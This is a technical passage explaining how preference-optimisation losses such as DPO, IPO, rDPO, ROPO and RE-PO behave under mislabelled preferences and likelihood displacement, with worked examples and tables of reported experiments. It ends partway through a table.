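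The squared terms conflict with calibrated probabilities. If annotators split 80–20 and the data contain many labels, the squared terms on their own have their minimum at u₁ = 3 and u₂ = −3, a difference of 6. Adding the logistic term lowers the difference only to 5.8. Xiao and colleagues define the preference probability as σ(u₁ − u₂), which here is 0.997 instead of 0.8. However, p can still be approximately recovered. Multiplying the difference by β gives a margin of 0.58, which the link (1 + z)/2 converts to 0.79. On their own, the squared terms have the same optimal margin as (z − 1)², the form of IPO's loss used so far. The version of IPO that Xiao and colleagues give has a target half as large, so its optimal difference here is 3. Unlike either version of IPO, the squared terms also fix the level of each implicit reward.

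The method kept the preferred responses' implicit rewards positive. After training on UltraFeedback, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 34.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 21.8% for DPO and 28.1% before preference training. On a dialogue dataset, GPT-4 preferred the method's responses to the annotators' chosen ones 64.6% of the time, compared with 59.4% for DPO. Xiao and colleagues also improved IPO and SLiC by adding the same squared terms. These comparisons measure response quality, so they don't show whether the policies' preference probabilities became more accurate.

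## Mislabelled preferences

Annotators sometimes misread prompts, click the wrong button or judge carelessly, so a dataset can record the wrong response as the winner. Random flips move the preference probabilities that a strictly proper loss learns closer to 50%, but they don't change which response the majority prefers. With unlimited data and a flexible model, the trained model would still rank the preferred response higher in every pair. In experiments, many models rank some pairs incorrectly, and the number of errors depends on the loss.

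A label that goes against the majority isn't necessarily a mistake. If p = 0.8, one careful annotator in five prefers the second response, and that annotator's label is correct. A label is flipped only when it differs from what the annotator would have chosen with proper attention. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that found noise in 20% to 40% of preference labels. These estimates may include some honest disagreement, because one label per pair isn't enough to distinguish disagreement from error.

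### How flips change the optimum

Suppose each label flips with probability ε, whichever response won. The dataset then records a win for the first response with probability

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε.

The table shows a pair with p = 0.9. The last column gives the number of labels needed to estimate p as precisely as it could be without mislabelling, assuming that the developer knows ε and corrects for it.

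| Flip rate ε | Observed probability | Optimal margin, log or Brier rule | Optimal margin, squared loss (IPO) | Labels needed, relative to ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.52 | 0.64 | 2.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 0.48 | 5.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 16 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 68 |

At ε = 0.2, a model trained with any strictly proper loss learns 0.74 instead of 0.9, because 0.74 is the true probability of the labels in the dataset. With the sigmoid link, the optimal margin falls from 2.20 to 1.05. In DPO with β = 0.1, training then multiplies the reference model's odds by about 35,000 instead of 3.5 billion.

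If labels are flipped with probability ε below one half, the same response remains preferred, because the observed probability is above one half exactly when the true probability p is. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) concludes that if the model can represent any function, every classification-calibrated loss leads to the same accuracy with flipped labels as without them.

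Flips can also make a correct Bradley-Terry model wrong. Suppose A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. With a flip rate of ε = 0.2, the log-odds of the observed labels are 0.57 for A against B, 0.57 for B against C and 0.99 for A against C. The model requires the first two to add up to the third, but they no longer do. This needn't change the ranking. When all pairs are equally common, the log rule ranks responses by average win rate, and flips turn a win rate W into (1 − 2ε)W + ε, which preserves the order. Under IPO's squared loss, the optimal margins all shrink by the factor 1 − 2ε, so they add up after the flips if they did before.

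### Corrections that use the flip rate

The oldest remedy is label smoothing, which treats each label as slightly uncertain. Let z be the recorded winner's margin and L the logistic loss. The smoothed loss is

(1 − ε)L(z) + εL(−z).

*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) attributes the use of label smoothing in DPO to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, which called it conservative DPO (cDPO). For the logistic loss, L(−z) equals L(z) + z, where z is the margin, so smoothing only adds a penalty of εz. The pull on the margin becomes (1 − q) − ε, where q is the probability the model gives to the labelled preference. This pull reaches zero when q = 1 − ε and reverses above that, so even a memorised label gives a finite margin, which is 1.39 when ε = 0.2.

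On average, smoothing has the same effect as randomly flipping the labels a second time, so it doesn't undo the original flips. The pair with p = 0.9 has an observed probability of 0.74 at ε = 0.2, and cDPO shrinks this further, to 0.64, which protects against overconfidence but makes the estimate of p worse.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proposed a correction called robust DPO (rDPO), which subtracts the second term instead of adding it:

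[(1 − ε)L(z) − εL(−z)] / (1 − 2ε).

This works because of what happens when the loss is averaged over the labels the dataset might record. If z is the true winner's margin, then with probability 1 − ε the label is right and the numerator is (1 − ε)L(z) − εL(−z). With probability ε the label is wrong and the numerator is (1 − ε)L(−z) − εL(z). In the average, the L(−z) terms cancel and the coefficients of L(z) add up to (1 − ε)² − ε², which is 1 − 2ε. Dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves L(z), the loss on the clean label, so the optimum returns to 0.9.

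For the logistic loss, the formula simplifies to L(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε). The second term adds a constant pull toward each recorded winner of ε/(1 − 2ε), which is ⅓ at ε = 0.2 and 2 at ε = 0.4. When a pair has many labels, the pulls from labels on opposite sides offset each other so that the margin settles at the correct value. When a pair has one label and the model memorises it, nothing opposes the extra pull, and the margin grows in proportion to training time rather than to the logarithm of training time.

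The correction also makes the loss noisier. For a given margin z, the variance that flips add to it is ε(1 − ε)z²/(1 − 2ε)², or 0.44z² at ε = 0.2 and 6z² at ε = 0.4. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound for policies that train only a last layer on fixed features. By that bound, rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as DPO needs without flips, which is 2.8 times as many at ε = 0.2 and 25 times at ε = 0.4. (The table's figures are higher because they concern a pair with a strong preference. For an evenly split pair, they would equal the bound's.)

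The developer must also know ε. If the true rate is 0.1 and the developer assumes 0.2, the correction turns the observed 0.82 into (0.82 − 0.2)/0.6, which is 1.03. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the margin has no finite optimum.

A third approach puts the flips into the link. If the model's clean probability is q, the recorded label should have probability (1 − 2ε)q + ε, and the developer can apply the log rule to that number:

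−log[(1 − 2ε)q + ε].

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues reject this loss because its average over the flips differs from the clean loss. The two do differ, but the optimum is still correct because the log rule makes (1 − 2ε)q + ε match the observed probability, which happens only when q = p. Unlike rDPO's loss, this loss can't exceed −log ε, which is 1.61 at ε = 0.2.

### Symmetric losses

A symmetric loss needs no estimate of ε. For such a loss, L(z) + L(−z) equals a constant K, so a flipped label changes the loss from L(z) to K − L(z). If R is a model's average loss on clean labels, its average loss on flipped ones is

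(1 − ε)R + ε(K − R) = (1 − 2ε)R + εK.

With a symmetric loss, the expected loss on noisy labels increases linearly with R, the expected loss on clean labels, whenever the flip rate ε is below one half. A model with a lower loss than another on clean labels therefore also has a lower expected loss on noisy ones. This result doesn't depend on what the models can represent, so it applies to a badly restricted reward model as well as a flexible one. Applying the rDPO correction to a symmetric loss only shifts and rescales it. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that only symmetric losses rank all possible models, including randomised ones, the same way with and without flips.

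Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*, studied smooth convex losses that never increase with the margin, have a negative slope at zero and approach zero as the margin grows, such as the logistic and exponential losses. For any such loss and any flip rate between 0 and ½, they constructed a dataset that a linear model can classify perfectly when no labels are flipped. When labels are flipped at that rate, the linear model that minimises the expected loss misclassifies half of the clean examples.

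Their construction carries over to preferences. Suppose a reward model has two features, with trainable weights w₁ and w₂, and there are four equally common pairs on which annotators agree. The preferred response's advantage on the two features is (1, 0) in the first pair, (0.05, −0.05) in the second and third, and (0.05, 0.25) in the fourth. Setting w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 ranks every pair correctly. With ε = 0.2, however, the expected logistic loss is lowest at w₁ = 1.64 and w₂ = 2.60. The margins are then 1.64, −0.05, −0.05 and 0.73, so the model ranks the second and third pairs incorrectly.

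Flips cause this by giving every pair the same finite target, a margin of 1.39. The first pair reaches it with a modest w₁, and a large increase in w₁ would raise that pair's loss. The other three pairs have small feature differences and need much larger weights, but only w₂ can grow freely. Raising w₂ moves the fourth pair towards its target five times as fast as it moves the second or third away. Without flips there is no finite target, so w₁ can keep growing until all four pairs are ranked correctly.

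Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, attribute the failure to the linear model rather than the convex loss. They first extended the negative result to proper losses that treat the two outcomes differently. Then they trained other kinds of model, such as decision trees, on Long and Servedio's data with the same losses and the same type of algorithm. These models learned the best possible predictor at any flip rate. A reward model with one trainable layer on frozen features is a linear model of the kind covered by the theorem, while a language model trained end to end is closer to the more flexible models.

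Van Rooyen and colleagues show that the unhinged loss, 1 − z, is the only loss that is both convex and symmetric, up to scaling and shifting. The theorem does not apply to it because it has no lower limit. They also show that strong regularisation, which penalises large weights, makes most smooth convex losses behave like the unhinged loss. Small weights keep z close to 0, where any smooth loss is nearly a straight line. A strongly regularised logistic model gets all four pairs above right despite the flips. Early DPO training is similar, because every margin starts at zero and correct and flipped labels carry equal weight in the updates.

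Robustness in this sense means only that flips do no extra harm. In this example, a model trained with IPO's squared loss gets the same two pairs wrong whether or not labels flip. *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) gives a similar example for the unhinged loss, with three kinds of case that a linear model could classify perfectly. A linear model trained to minimise the unhinged loss on clean labels, with a limit on the size of its weights, gets half of the cases wrong. The loss rewards widening a margin that is already right as much as correcting one that is wrong.

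A symmetric loss also gives up the sizes of the rewards, so its margins don't show how strongly annotators prefer a response. Liang and colleagues keep some of that information by mixing the logistic and sigmoid losses. With α controlling the mixture, their loss is

[4α/(1 + α)²] · [L(z) + α σ(−z)].

They set α = 14 in their main experiments, so the sigmoid loss dominates. The logistic part gives the mixture a finite optimum that still increases with p. They chose this shape because DPO's gradient is largest when the model confidently disagrees with a label, and in those cases the label may well be wrong.

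The next table compares each loss's pull on a recorded winner whose predicted probability is q. The last column gives the optimal q for the pair with p = 0.9 when 20% of labels flip.

| Loss, with ε = 0.2 where it appears | q = 0.01 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 | q = 0.99 | Optimal q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| cDPO | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.19 | 0.64 |
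| rDPO | 1.32 | 1.23 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| Log rule with flips in the link | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Sigmoid | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.01 | tends to 1 |
| ROPO's mixture, α = 14 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.97 |

Two of these losses nearly ignore a label that the model confidently contradicts, but only one of the two is symmetric. The log rule with flips in the link is one of these two losses, and it still recovers p. rDPO also recovers p but gives such labels its strongest pull. At ε = 0.4, its pull varies only between 2 and 3, which makes it close to the unhinged loss.

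### Experiments with flipped labels

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in reward and flipped 40% of the 10,000 training labels. After 1,000 steps, the mean reward was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.90 for SLiC (hinge loss), 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for cDPO and 0.82 for IPO. DPO trained on the unflipped labels also reached 0.99. rDPO's correction for flipped labels therefore worked almost perfectly in this test, where the flip rate was known and the original labels were clean.

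Nishimori and colleagues compared symmetric losses with convex ones on pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The true reward of an image was its digit, and Bradley-Terry probabilities determined the original labels. They trained a small network on 10,000 pairs for 100 epochs, then measured how often it gave the larger digit the higher reward. The last column of the table is this report's own calculation of the share of training labels that favour the larger digit, assuming that all ten digits are equally common.

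| Accuracy (%) at | Logistic | Hinge | Unhinged | Ramp | Sigmoid | *Labels favouring the larger digit* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0 | 89.8 | 89.4 | 77.7 | 92.2 | 91.2 | *91.4* |
| ε = 0.1 | 80.8 | 81.2 | 76.9 | 89.9 | 88.9 | *83.1* |
| ε = 0.2 | 73.9 | 74.5 | 74.0 | 86.8 | 85.6 | *74.9* |
| ε = 0.3 | 66.2 | 66.5 | 70.0 | 82.2 | 80.9 | *66.6* |
| ε = 0.4 | 58.3 | 57.6 | 61.6 | 70.8 | 68.8 | *58.3* |

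The logistic loss most likely collapses because the network memorises the training labels, errors included, over 100 epochs. With unlimited data, the logistic optimum would still rank the digits correctly at ε = 0.4, because each digit's average win rate rises with its value and flips preserve that order. The network can also recognise digits well enough, since it reaches 92% accuracy with the ramp loss. That leaves finite data as the cause. At every flip rate, the logistic accuracy is within 2.5 points of the share of correct labels, which is roughly what we would see if the network had memorised those labels and treated each new pair like a similar one from training.

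The proof for symmetric losses doesn't fully explain their advantage either, because it compares expected losses and doesn't cover memorisation. The small gradients that the ramp and sigmoid losses give to confident errors may matter more. The unhinged loss is also symmetric but has the same size of gradient on every pair, and it has the lowest accuracy of the five on clean labels. However, flipped labels reduce its accuracy the least, by 16 points compared with 21 for ramp and 32 for logistic. Nishimori and colleagues didn't test the Brier loss on σ(z), which would help to separate the two explanations because it has small gradients on confident errors but isn't symmetric.

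They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2 3B, a small open language model, on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback for one epoch. GPT-4o-mini compared the results with reference responses, giving these win rates:

| Win rate (%) | ε = 0 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.3 | 58.3 | 57.0 | 55.5 |
| cDPO | 60.2 | 56.8 | 55.4 | 54.4 |
| rDPO | 60.4 | 58.1 | 56.6 | 55.2 |
| ROPO's mixture | 62.9 | 62.9 | 61.0 | 58.4 |
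| Ramp | 61.2 | 62.1 | 60.6 | 59.5 |
| Sigmoid | 63.3 | 63.5 | 62.8 | 60.7 |

The sigmoid loss beats DPO by 5.2 points at ε = 0.4, but it leads by 3.0 points with no flipped labels, so the flips account for less than half of the gap. On a second dataset, Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, the sigmoid loss's lead grows from 1.3 to 2.5 points, and the ramp loss matches DPO at ε = 0.4.

The original labels may contain errors, which could explain part of the lead at ε = 0. But all methods used the same learning rate and β = 0.1, and the same β regularises differently under different losses, so tuning DPO separately might close some of the gap. The ten random seeds behind each average varied only the generation of responses, so the reported spread leaves out differences between training runs.

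Memorisation is a weaker explanation here than for MNIST, because the model saw each pair only once. The flips also weaken the training signal. At ε = 0.4, about 8,000 of the 20,000 labels are flipped and cancel another 8,000, which leaves a net signal of 4,000 labels, a fifth of the total. This is equally true of every loss at the start of training. A policy that moves a fifth as far from the reference model in the right direction will win fewer comparisons, even if it still ranks the responses correctly. Im and Li take a similar view in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*. They analyse a limited number of steps instead of assuming that training converges, and find that the harm from flips depends on the number of samples and the distribution of preferences as well as the flip rate.

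rDPO did no better than DPO in this test, even though the researchers gave it the true rate of added flips. If the original labels were already 20% wrong, adding 20% would bring the total to 32%, so the correction would be too small. The result may not be a fair test, however. The formula for rDPO in the paper's appendix has a plus sign where the original has a minus, which would turn it into rescaled label smoothing if the code did the same.

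Liang and colleagues trained models for longer on three datasets. When they flipped 20% of the labels in a summarisation dataset, the win rate of a DPO-trained Mistral-7B fell from 56.8% after one epoch to 48.6% after three. With the full ROPO method, the win rate rose from 68.8% to 77.8% over the same period. Besides using the mixed loss, ROPO removes the 20% of pairs with the highest loss and generates new responses for their prompts, so most of these figures don't measure the effect of the mixed loss alone.

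One comparison on UltraFeedback isolates the effect of the loss. Without added flips, ROPO's mixture had a win rate of 89.2%, against 90.6% for DPO, though the researchers took the DPO figure from an earlier published model. With 40% of labels flipped, the mixture had 86.3% and DPO 82.7%. Filtering raised ROPO's rate to 88.1%. The sigmoid loss helps filtering because it separates flipped pairs from clean ones more easily than DPO's loss does. The researchers calculate that when annotators split 60–40 and 30% of labels flip, the model's probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of their optimum to guarantee that a flipped pair has a higher loss than a clean one under DPO, but only within 50 points under the sigmoid loss.

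### Flips that depend on the pair or the annotator

All the calculations so far use one flip rate for every pair. Real errors follow patterns, but some patterns have the same effect as a single flip rate. Suppose annotators tend to pick whichever response comes first, so that labels flip 10% of the time when the first response should win and 30% of the time when it should lose. If the order is random, each response comes first half the time, and the effect is the same as flipping 20% of all labels. Nishimori and colleagues prove a general version of this.

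Annotators may also favour GPT-4's responses over an older model's regardless of quality. Randomising the order of the responses doesn't remove this bias, because it applies whichever response comes first. Suppose 30% of careful annotators would prefer GPT-4's response, and the bias flips 40% of the labels that should have favoured the older model's. The probability that a label favours GPT-4's response is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58, so most labels favour it when most should favour the older model's. No choice of loss can correct this without other information about the bias.

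Annotators also make more mistakes when two responses are similar, which Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their theory. If a pair has its own flip rate ε, equal in both directions and below one half, the truly preferred response is still labelled as preferred more often than not. Under a symmetric loss, the pair's expected loss is 1 − 2ε times its clean loss, plus a constant. Training on noisy labels is therefore like training on clean labels with less weight on the error-prone pairs. If 40% of labels flip on close pairs and 5% on obvious ones, the weights are 0.2 and 0.9. A flexible model still learns the same preferences as it would from clean labels, but a restricted one will fit the obvious pairs at the expense of the close ones.

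Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate how reliable each annotator is while training the policy. Let η be the probability that an annotator's label is correct, so that 1 − η plays the role of ε. The method, robust enhanced policy optimization (RE-PO), alternates between two steps. First, it computes the probability that a recorded label is correct, given the model's current q for the recorded winner:

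w = ηq / [ηq + (1 − η)(1 − q)].

Next, it trains on the log loss with w as a soft label, and moves η towards the average w of that annotator's labels. For example, with η = 0.9, a label to which the model assigns probability q = 0.5 gets w = 0.9. At q = 0.1, w falls to 0.5, and at q = 0.01 it falls to 0.08.

RE-PO weakens the effect of a suspicious label but doesn't reverse it when η is above one half, although the paper says a low w trains the model towards the opposite preference. The pull on the recorded winner's margin is w − q, which is positive for any such η. At q = 0.01 it is 0.07, compared with 0.99 under DPO. This pull is also exactly the gradient of the log rule with flips in the link, so RE-PO with η fixed is that loss in another form, and what it adds is the estimate of η.

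It is hard to estimate how often labels are flipped from a single annotator's labels. An observed probability of 0.74 could come from p = 0.9 with 20% of labels flipped, or from p = 0.74 with none. Cao and colleagues prove that their estimates of η converge to the true value if the model's preference probabilities are already correct, which is what training is supposed to achieve. In a test with added noise that treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth, the estimates tracked reliability closely. Having many annotators helps because the model can compare their labels.

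The researchers measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model as judge. On Mistral-7B, trained on UltraFeedback prompts without added label flips, RE-PO raised DPO's win rate from 28.5% to 35.5%, while label smoothing reached 29.7% and rDPO 28.1%. On Llama-3-8B, RE-PO raised DPO's win rate from 40.8% to 44.1%. RE-PO also improved DPO on MultiPref, a dataset labelled by 227 people, by 3.0 points for Mistral and 4.4 for Llama.

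The largest of these gains depends on the starting value of η. Mistral reached 35.5% when η started at 0.9, but about 31% when it started at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55, which is only 2 or 3 points better than DPO. Label smoothing did better than RE-PO in two of the eight combinations of method and model.

Cao and colleagues apply RE-PO to other losses by converting each into a probability, q = σ(L(−z) − L(z)). For the logistic loss, q is σ(z). For IPO's squared loss, the difference is (z + 1)² − (z − 1)² = 4z, so q is σ(4z) and RE-PO trains on the log rule with a sigmoid link. On Llama-3-8B, RE-PO raised IPO's win rate from 43.6% to 48.3%, but some of that gain may come from replacing the squared loss with a logistic one.

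## From fitted margins to what the policy says

A policy can match every preference probability in the data and still mostly write responses that no annotator has seen. Its margin for a pair stays the same when both responses' probabilities fall by the same factor. Suppose the reference model gives each response in a pair a probability of 10%. One trained policy gives them 20% and 2%, and another gives them 0.1% and 0.01%. The preferred response is ten times as likely as the other under both policies, so any loss that depends only on the margin is the same for both. But the second policy writes a response outside the pair about 99.9% of the time.

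### How a preferred response loses probability

In a policy with a separate adjustable score for each response, a small training step on one pair always makes the preferred response more likely, because it raises that response's score and lowers the other's by the same amount. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* adds that DPO gives no update to a response that never appears in the data, and that a response gains probability when its true win rate exceeds the win rate the model predicts.

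A language model doesn't have a separate score for each response, because all responses share the same parameters. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied one consequence in *Unintentional Unalignment*. In what they call likelihood displacement, the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls during training along with the loss. Their analysis covers convex losses that depend only on the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses, and that decrease as this difference grows near the starting point. These include DPO, IPO and SLiC without its extra supervised term.

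Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities in the model's parameters. With gradient flow on a single pair, the preferred response's log-probability changes at a rate proportional to

−L′(z) · ⟨g₁, g₁ − g₂⟩,

where the angle brackets denote an inner product. The factor −L′(z) is positive while the loss is still widening the margin, so the inner product alone determines whether the preferred response gains or loses probability. The Brier loss on σ(z) isn't convex, but it also falls at every margin, so the same argument applies. With one pair, then, all these losses take the model along the same path at different speeds, though IPO stops partway.

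The inner product can be negative even when each response is a single token. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying a vector for that token with a hidden vector that represents the text so far. Suppose the vectors have only one component, which measures how negative an answer is, and it is −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" lowers the hidden vector's value. If it falls from 0 to −1, the odds of "No" against "Never" rise from 1 to 2.7, but the probability of "No" falls from 33% to 11% and that of "Yes" rises from 33% to 84%. Training can also change the token vectors, and Razin and colleagues show that if only those change, the preferred token can't lose probability.

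They tested this on real models by training each one with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. In every run they reported, the preferred token's probability dropped at some point, by between 0.21 and 0.96. In the small open model OLMo-1B, training "No" over "Never" took "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. The largest drop was in Llama-3-8B, where training "Yes" over "No" took "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because other spellings of "yes" gained. They found similar results with IPO.

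For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs cause displacement. Let h₁ be the sum of the hidden vectors at each token of the preferred response, and h₂ the same sum for the other response. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

⟨h₁, h₂⟩ − ‖h₁‖².

They trained models on subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs chosen by this score. The preferred responses' log-probability fell more in subsets with higher scores and rose in subsets with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

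Their main experiment was on safety training. They took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, generated two responses to each unsafe prompt, and labelled refusals as preferred. In more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, so a separate reward model chose between them. DPO training then lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Refusals fell by similar amounts on test prompts. As with "No" and "Never", the models learned to prefer one refusal to another and became more likely to comply.

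Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores raised the refusal rate instead. Adding a supervised loss term that directly raises the preferred response's probability also prevented the drop, but it increased refusals less than filtering did. Displacement isn't always this harmful. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has often improved general instruction following, so the lost probability may often go to responses that are just as good.

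Later work has repeatedly found the same pattern. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows the preferred response's log-probability rising slowly under DPO and then declining, while the other response's falls throughout. *ACPO* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall in models that handle images as well as text. Bareilles and colleagues tracked single gradient steps in six Llama models and found that the preferred response's score could rise or fall. They guarantee that extra evidence won't reduce a response's lead, but the guarantee doesn't cover the response's own score. In September 2026, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* still called displacement a critical issue for DPO and its variants.

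### How far the loss can change the balance

The choice of scoring rule can't change how a training step on one pair divides its effort between raising the preferred response and lowering the other. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, write the step for any loss on the two log-probabilities as

a₁g₁ − a₂g₂,

where a₁ and a₂ are positive weights that depend on the loss. If the loss depends only on the margin, the chain rule makes a₁ and a₂ equal. DPO and IPO give them different sizes, but the ratio between them is always 1.

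Let k be the cosine of the angle between g₁ and g₂, which is usually positive in fine-tuning. A small step then raises the preferred response and lowers the other when the ratio a₁/a₂ lies between

k‖g₂‖/‖g₁‖ and ‖g₂‖/(k‖g₁‖).

With k = 0.8 and gradients of equal length, the range is 0.8 to 1.25, so a ratio of 1 works. If the rejected response's gradient is 1.5 times as long, the range is 1.2 to 1.875, so a ratio of 1 is too low and both responses lose probability under every margin loss.

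Almost the same condition applies to the CHES score, which is positive exactly when k‖h₂‖ > ‖h₁‖, where k is now the cosine between the summed hidden vectors. Summing over more tokens tends to increase ‖h₂‖, which explains why Razin and colleagues often found that the rejected response was longer in pairs with high scores.

The scoring rule still has an indirect effect when there are many pairs, because it determines how much each pair contributes to a batch. A rule that gives less weight to pairs with high CHES scores should cause less displacement. But w(q) depends only on the margin, which starts at zero both for two similar refusals and for a refusal paired with a harmful answer, so both pairs initially get the same weight.

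To change the ratio for a single pair, a developer has to change the form of the loss. Adding a supervised term increases a₁ alone. SimPO divides each log-probability by the response's length, so a₁/a₂ equals the rejected response's length divided by the preferred one's. This moves the ratio in the right direction when the rejected response is longer. Other methods, such as DIL-BCE, apply separate functions to the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, u₁ and u₂. The weights in DIL-BCE are σ(−u₁) and σ(u₂), so if both log-ratios have fallen to −1, the preferred response gets 2.7 times the weight of the rejected one.

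Chen, Wu and colleagues also propose rescaling the two weights during training so that their ratio stays at ‖g₂‖/‖g₁‖, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. On Mistral-7B this raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3% to 36.4%. Most of that gain came from fixing a failed run. Without rescaling, the DPO model scored 22.7% on a mostly four-option science test, about what guessing would give. SimPO already averaged 36.4% and didn't improve. On Qwen2.5-7B, DPO gained only half a point. Using separate terms doesn't guarantee good results either. DDRO, another method that uses them, averaged 16.5% on Mistral before rescaling and 36.3% after.

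### A penalty on the data, not on the policy's own responses

DPO's derivation starts with a KL penalty that applies to every response the policy could generate, but the resulting loss has a much narrower penalty. When Tang and colleagues average the earlier expansion near the reference model over the dataset, the penalty term is proportional to the average of ρ², where ρ is the difference between a pair's two log-ratios.

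To compare this with the KL divergence, write u(y) for log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], a single response's log-ratio. The KL divergence is the average of u over the policy's own responses. Its gradient is the sum of u∇π, plus a sum of ∇π that vanishes because the probabilities always add up to one. Since ∇π = π∇u, this leaves

∇KL = average over y drawn from π of ∇[½u(y)²].

Both penalties therefore have the gradient of an average square, but the KL penalty averages over responses from the current policy, while the data penalty averages over pairs from a fixed dataset. If the policy starts producing a kind of response that isn't in the dataset, the KL gradient pushes against the change, but the data penalty's gradient may not.

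The data penalty also uses the difference between two log-ratios, so it doesn't change when both shift by the same amount. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the data compare only A with B. A policy that gives them probabilities of 0.045, 0.045 and 0.91 has ρ = 0, so its penalty is zero, but its KL divergence from the reference model is 1.80.

Tang and colleagues constructed a counterexample with continuous outcomes instead of text. The reference model and the data distribution are each a mixture of three bell curves, and the policy is the reference model shifted left or right by an adjustable amount. Both penalties are zero when the shift is zero, but the data penalty has several local minima, some at shifts far from zero. Gradient descent on that penalty can settle in one of these and leave the KL divergence high.

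In practice, training starts at the reference model, where the two penalties agree more closely. Tang and colleagues tracked both penalties while training a summarisation model with the squared loss. With large β, they rose together: the data penalty went from about 0.03 to 3 and the KL divergence from about 0.3 to 30. With small β, the policy moved further from the reference model and the relationship between the penalties became much weaker. The results were similar for other losses, although the KL divergence varied slightly more under the logistic loss.

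In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion that is not limited to policies near the reference model. They prove that DPO's loss also follows from a problem whose penalty covers only responses in the dataset, so moving probability to an unseen response carries no penalty. If some unseen response has at least as high a reward as those in the data, the optimal policy gives every response in the data at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its reference probability.

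The figure of 1/e comes from the function t log t, which defines the KL divergence, where t is the ratio of policy to reference probability. This function has its minimum at t = 1/e. The result shows only that the loss doesn't rule out such a policy, not that DPO training ends at one.

Their remedy keeps the logistic loss but replaces t log t with ½(log t)², which has its minimum at t = 1. Each response's reward becomes β(log t)/t instead of β log t, so it drops much faster as the response loses probability. With β = 0.1 and p = 0.8, a policy that keeps the preferred response at its reference probability reaches the optimal margin when the other response falls to 14% of its reference probability. Under DPO, the other response would have to fall to about a millionth of its reference probability. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on Reddit summaries, the new loss reduced displacement and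 performed about as well as DPO.

### Policies that rank their training pairs wrongly

A positive margin means that the policy favours the preferred response more than the reference model does, but the policy may still give the other response a higher probability. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the other. Four well-known open chat models, trained with DPO or RLHF, had ranking accuracies below 60% on most of the common preference datasets.

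On one dataset with several annotators per pair, the four models had accuracies of 40% to 42%, or 53% to 54% after correcting for length. The researchers calculated that perfect training would have given median uncorrected accuracies of 93% to 99% over a range of β. This calculation overstates the ideal accuracy because it used a preference probability just below 1 whenever annotators were unanimous, which allows a very large change in the odds. Some of the models may also never have trained on these pairs.

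In a more telling, controlled experiment, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO for five epochs and checked how it ranked a sample of its training pairs. When validation loss was lowest, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mainly because the policy widened the margin on pairs that were already in the right order.

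Their explanation starts from c, the log of how many times more likely the reference model makes the rejected response than the preferred one. The policy ranks the pair correctly only if its margin is at least βc, which under DPO means a loss no higher than −log σ(βc). A longer response usually has a lower probability, so c can easily be 20 when the preferred response is longer. With β = 0.1, the margin must then reach 2 and the loss must fall from 0.69 to 0.13.

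The table combines this condition with the optimal margins from earlier to show how much the choice of loss matters. It gives the lowest preference probability p at which the optimal policy ranks a pair correctly when β = 0.1, counting a tie as correct.

| c | Log or Brier with sigmoid link | Exponential | Squared (IPO) | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.75 | any above ½ |
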